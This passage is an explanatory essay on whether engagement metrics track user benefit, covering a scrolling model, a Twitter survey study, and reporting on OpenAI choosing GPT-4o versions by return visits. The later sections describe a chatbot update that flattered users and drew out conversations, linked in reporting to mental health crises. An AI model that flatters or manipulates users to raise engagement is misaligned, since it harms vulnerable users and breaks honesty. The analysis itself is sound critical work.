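average benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the posts the user wanted to see, and the second covers the posts they kept scrolling through afterwards. If the benefit would be negative, the user's deliberate side decides not to open the app.

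Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.75, and the company tries posts that are harder and harder to stop scrolling through.

| Chance of scrolling on automatically (p) | Posts per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Sessions become twice as long while the benefit falls to nothing, and then the user suddenly quits. Until then, every test the company runs looks like a success. If the company had found posts that kept the user's deliberate side interested for longer, with p at 0 and q at 0.875, sessions would also average 8 posts, but the benefit would be 8. The company can't distinguish these two cases by session length.

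Posts that are hard to stop scrolling through may also be more enjoyable. If v is 2 + p in the same example, the benefit rises from 4 to 5 as p increases to 0.5, then falls to 0 at a p of about 0.88, where sessions are longest, at 11.5 posts. Engagement is therefore a good guide to benefit only until p reaches 0.5, and nothing in the session data shows where that point is.

Kleinberg and colleagues count only the deliberate side's view as the user's real interest, which is a value judgement. They also assume that users can estimate how much good the app does them. If so, a return visit is better evidence of benefit than a long session, because the deliberate side decides whether to come back. But a return shows only that the user expects some benefit. In the example, the user with a benefit of 1 comes back as reliably as the one with a benefit of 4.

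### What Twitter's users wanted to see

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023 to find out whether people want what they engage with. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets chosen for each person by Twitter's algorithm, which ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

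The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the most recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations), as well as more partisanship and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24 each). They also made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but for political tweets they preferred the most recent ones (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm ranks tweets. Engagement was therefore a weak but usable guide to what people wanted in general, and a misleading one for political tweets.

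Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's timeline, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side and the effect on how readers felt about both sides stayed about the same. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore make a feed more one-sided. For race and religion, by contrast, the Facebook audits had suggested that more deliberate choices reduce the preference for one's own group.

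This cost may be avoidable. The third timeline could draw on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had chosen, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. When a participant liked several tweets equally, the researchers also tried choosing the less hostile ones. That greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

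### Choosing the chatbot people come back to

A company can also let users' behaviour shape a chatbot without training on that behaviour, by making several versions and keeping the one people use most. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes this happening at OpenAI. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure there. Engineers had made many candidates for the next version of GPT-4o, and the company chose a handful that scored well for intelligence and safety and tested them on some of its users.

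The sycophantic ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within days of its release was known internally as HH. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH flattered users and prolonged conversations too much, but OpenAI released it anyway.

Besides the thumbs ratings mentioned earlier, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day, the Wall Street Journal reported in passages quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Early versions that relied heavily on such signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Because the model was popular, engineers kept using the signals for later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too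 much could make it unsafe.

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to its March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. We can't tell from these cases how many crises a different version would have prevented, or whether choosing versions by return visits caused any of them.

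OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology earlier followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, a measure that rises with use would have given good scores to the conversations of the people doing worst.

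OpenAI called the release of HH "the wrong call" and promised to block launches over concerns about a model's behaviour even when user trials look good. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. But in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A spokesperson defended the company's attention to return visits, saying they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

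Return visits are some evidence that a chatbot is useful, since people tend to return to useful tools. Time spent is a weaker measure, because a slow or talkative chatbot can increase it without helping anyone. Yet according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds" at xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, to track in detail how long people spent using it.

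Asking users what they want would not always have told OpenAI anything different from what their behaviour showed. When the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Some protested that newer models lacked its warmth, and OpenAI acknowledged that losing it would be frustrating. Their daily use and their stated preferences agreed, so OpenAI would have needed other evidence, such as tests for sycophancy, to find out whether the model was good for them. Its release process did not include such tests when it launched HH.
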